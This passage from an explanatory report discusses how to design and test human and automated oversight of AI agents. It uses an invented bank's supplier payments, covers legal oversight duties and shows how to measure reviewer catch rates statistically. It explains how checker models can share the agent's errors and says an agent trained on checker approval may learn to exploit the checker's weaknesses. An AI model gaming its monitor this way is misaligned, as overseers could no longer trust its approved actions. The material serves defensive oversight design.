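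The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because both would remove most routine approvals. Specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend a human checkpoint for high-impact actions however confident the AI is, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). A post on AWS's security blog also recommends that a person approve an agent's code before it reaches production. Mitchell and colleagues want to reserve reviewers' attention for decisions that need it.

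They differ more on how much a firm should invest in the remaining reviews, which depends on whether better working conditions raise the catch rate. At the invented London branch, a catch rate above about 10 percent covers the cost of review, so even a fairly inattentive reviewer can be worthwhile. A €12 purchase of printer paper isn't worth reviewing even if the reviewer is perfect.

Normalisation of deviance can also affect firms that remove the reviewer. Willison (2025) highlighted the argument that, because trusting an AI system's output usually works, organisations gradually skip human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. If the invented bank removes its reviewers and finds no fraud for six months, its controls may be good, or nobody may have tried to defraud it yet.

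Security chiefs are divided on human review. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) quotes Vodafone's Emma Smith, who doesn't consider it a long-term solution for large operations. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, wouldn't let an agent lead its cyber defence today but expects that this may change. Both were discussing defence against attacks, where waiting for a person can help the attacker. A bank that can hold a payment for half an hour is under less time pressure.

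In the same article, Randall Degges of the software company Snyk suggests logging an AI system's decisions and checking how often a person would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100 percent, firms feel more confident about removing the person. This is a reasonable trial, but overall agreement is a poor measure when harm is rare. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, software that approves everything will match a perfect reviewer's decisions 99.8 percent of the time. A bank should therefore check agreement separately for the payments the person refused.

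### Automated checks and the law

Whether an automated check can satisfy a legal duty of human oversight depends on what the duty requires. Article 14 of the AI Act mostly requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. The invented bank could therefore let software check most of its loan agent's steps, as long as trained staff still follow the agent's work and can overrule or stop it.

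The software can't be the overseer, because the deployer must assign that role to people. If the staff stop checking the loan agent because the classifier flags no problems, the bank will have trouble showing that their oversight is effective. Returning to manual approval after three blocks doesn't solve this, since the classifier may never block the mistakes that matter.

Where the law reserves a decision for a person, an automated check can't replace that person. A classifier can't be one of the two people who must confirm a biometric match, or the clinician who refuses a treatment in California. Under the GDPR, a second AI system that approves the first one's loan refusals only adds another automated step. None of these rules cover the supplier payments, so the bank has more freedom there.

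### When the agent and its checker make the same mistake

An automated check adds little protection if it tends to miss the same harmful actions as the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a language model used as an evaluator may make errors that correlate with those of the system it evaluates, or agree with it too readily.

Suppose the invented bank receives 1,000 fraudulent invoices over several years. The agent rejects 900 and proposes to pay the other 100, which go to a checker that would catch 90 percent of the original 1,000. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about ten frauds get through. But if the agent also missed 60 of the 100 frauds the checker would miss, 60 get through. The checker would still catch 90 percent of all the fraudulent invoices, but it catches only 40 percent of those the agent proposes to pay. The bank should therefore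 test the checker on harmful payments that the agent has proposed.

Using a different model to review the agent probably reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Claude Code normally uses Claude Sonnet 5 as its classifier, but if that model is unavailable, the classifier may run on the same model as the agent. Even two unrelated models will make the same mistake if both trust a supplier register that contains the fraudster's account. Phoning the supplier on an old number is a better check because it uses information the fraudster doesn't control.

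Training can also make the problem worse if a developer rewards an agent whenever the checker approves its actions, because the agent may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. If one company supplies both the agent and its controls, the customer needs another way to find out whether the controls work. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, makes this point about cloud providers in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026).

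### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to put known errors among the real requests and count how many the reviewers refuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends doing this with synthetic failures, known bad outputs and replays of near misses. The bank already knows the right answer for an error it invented, but for a case from its own history, someone with enough time and information has to establish the right answer before the bank can compare it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

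The invented bank might create 50 harmful test payments, including changed accounts, duplicates and inflated amounts, and spread them over several weeks, different times of day and all its reviewers. Each should look like a normal request, and software outside the reviewers' control must stop any money from moving if someone approves it. A reviewer might phone the real supplier, who could be confused by questions about an unfamiliar invoice, so the bank should arrange the test with the supplier or have a colleague take the call.

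Suppose the reviewers refuse 40 of the 50 payments. Their measured catch rate is 80 percent, but with only 50 cases the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. Wilson's method gives a 95 percent interval for it. Let p be the measured rate, 0.8, let n be the number of planted errors, 50, and let z be 1.96, the standard value for a 95 percent interval. Then

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.779

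margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.109.

The interval runs from about 67 to 89 percent. If the bank repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to between 74 and 85 percent, so using four times as many planted errors roughly halves its width.

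Small tests are especially unreliable for comparisons. If the reviewers caught 40 of 50 errors in the morning and 34 of another 50 in the late afternoon, that would be weak evidence of fatigue, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six even if the time of day made no difference. Ranking individual reviewers is even harder, because the 95 percent interval for a reviewer who catches eight out of ten errors runs from 49 to 94 percent. The formula also requires independent cases, so the bank learns much less from 50 near-copies of one fraud than from 50 different ones.

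To learn why reviewers miss errors, the bank could give some of them plenty of time for the same planted cases. If they catch 95 percent and their hurried colleagues catch 70 percent, workload is probably the main problem. If both groups catch 70 percent, extra time won't help, and the bank should look at the review screen or the reviewers' training.

Planted errors also change the reviewer performance they are meant to measure. A reviewer who handles 24 requests a day and receives one planted error daily sees a harmful payment far more often than someone who meets only real frauds. This may keep the reviewer alert, which helps if the bank keeps planting errors. But a high catch rate during a short test doesn't show how well the same reviewers will do after it ends. Real fraudsters may also be more inventive than the staff who write the test cases.

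Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. Because fear of blame can make reviewers refuse payments needlessly, the bank should also plant difficult but legitimate payments and count how many they refuse.

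### Why refusal rates and review times mislead

Banks still need these tests even though their systems already record how often reviewers refuse a request and how long they take. Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring both for signs of declining attention. Both can serve as warnings, but neither measures how many harmful actions reviewers catch.

If the share of refused payments falls from 5 to 2 percent over a year, the reviewers may have become careless, or the agent may be proposing fewer bad payments. A rise is just as ambiguous, since reviewers might be catching more fraud or refusing more payments to honest suppliers. Planted errors remove much of this ambiguity because their number doesn't depend on the agent.

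Review time has a similar problem, because a bank that looked only at time could not tell whether a faster review came from a clearer screen or from missing information. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 38.6 seconds with a chronological log and 33.2 seconds with the same facts organised around the action's consequences, but they were no better at refusing unsafe requests with the log. The shortest prompt produced the fastest reviews and the most unsafe approvals.

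Measuring review time can also change how reviewers behave. If the bank requires at least two minutes per payment, a reviewer can leave the request open while answering emails. The records will make the review look careful, but the reviewer won't catch more of the planted errors.
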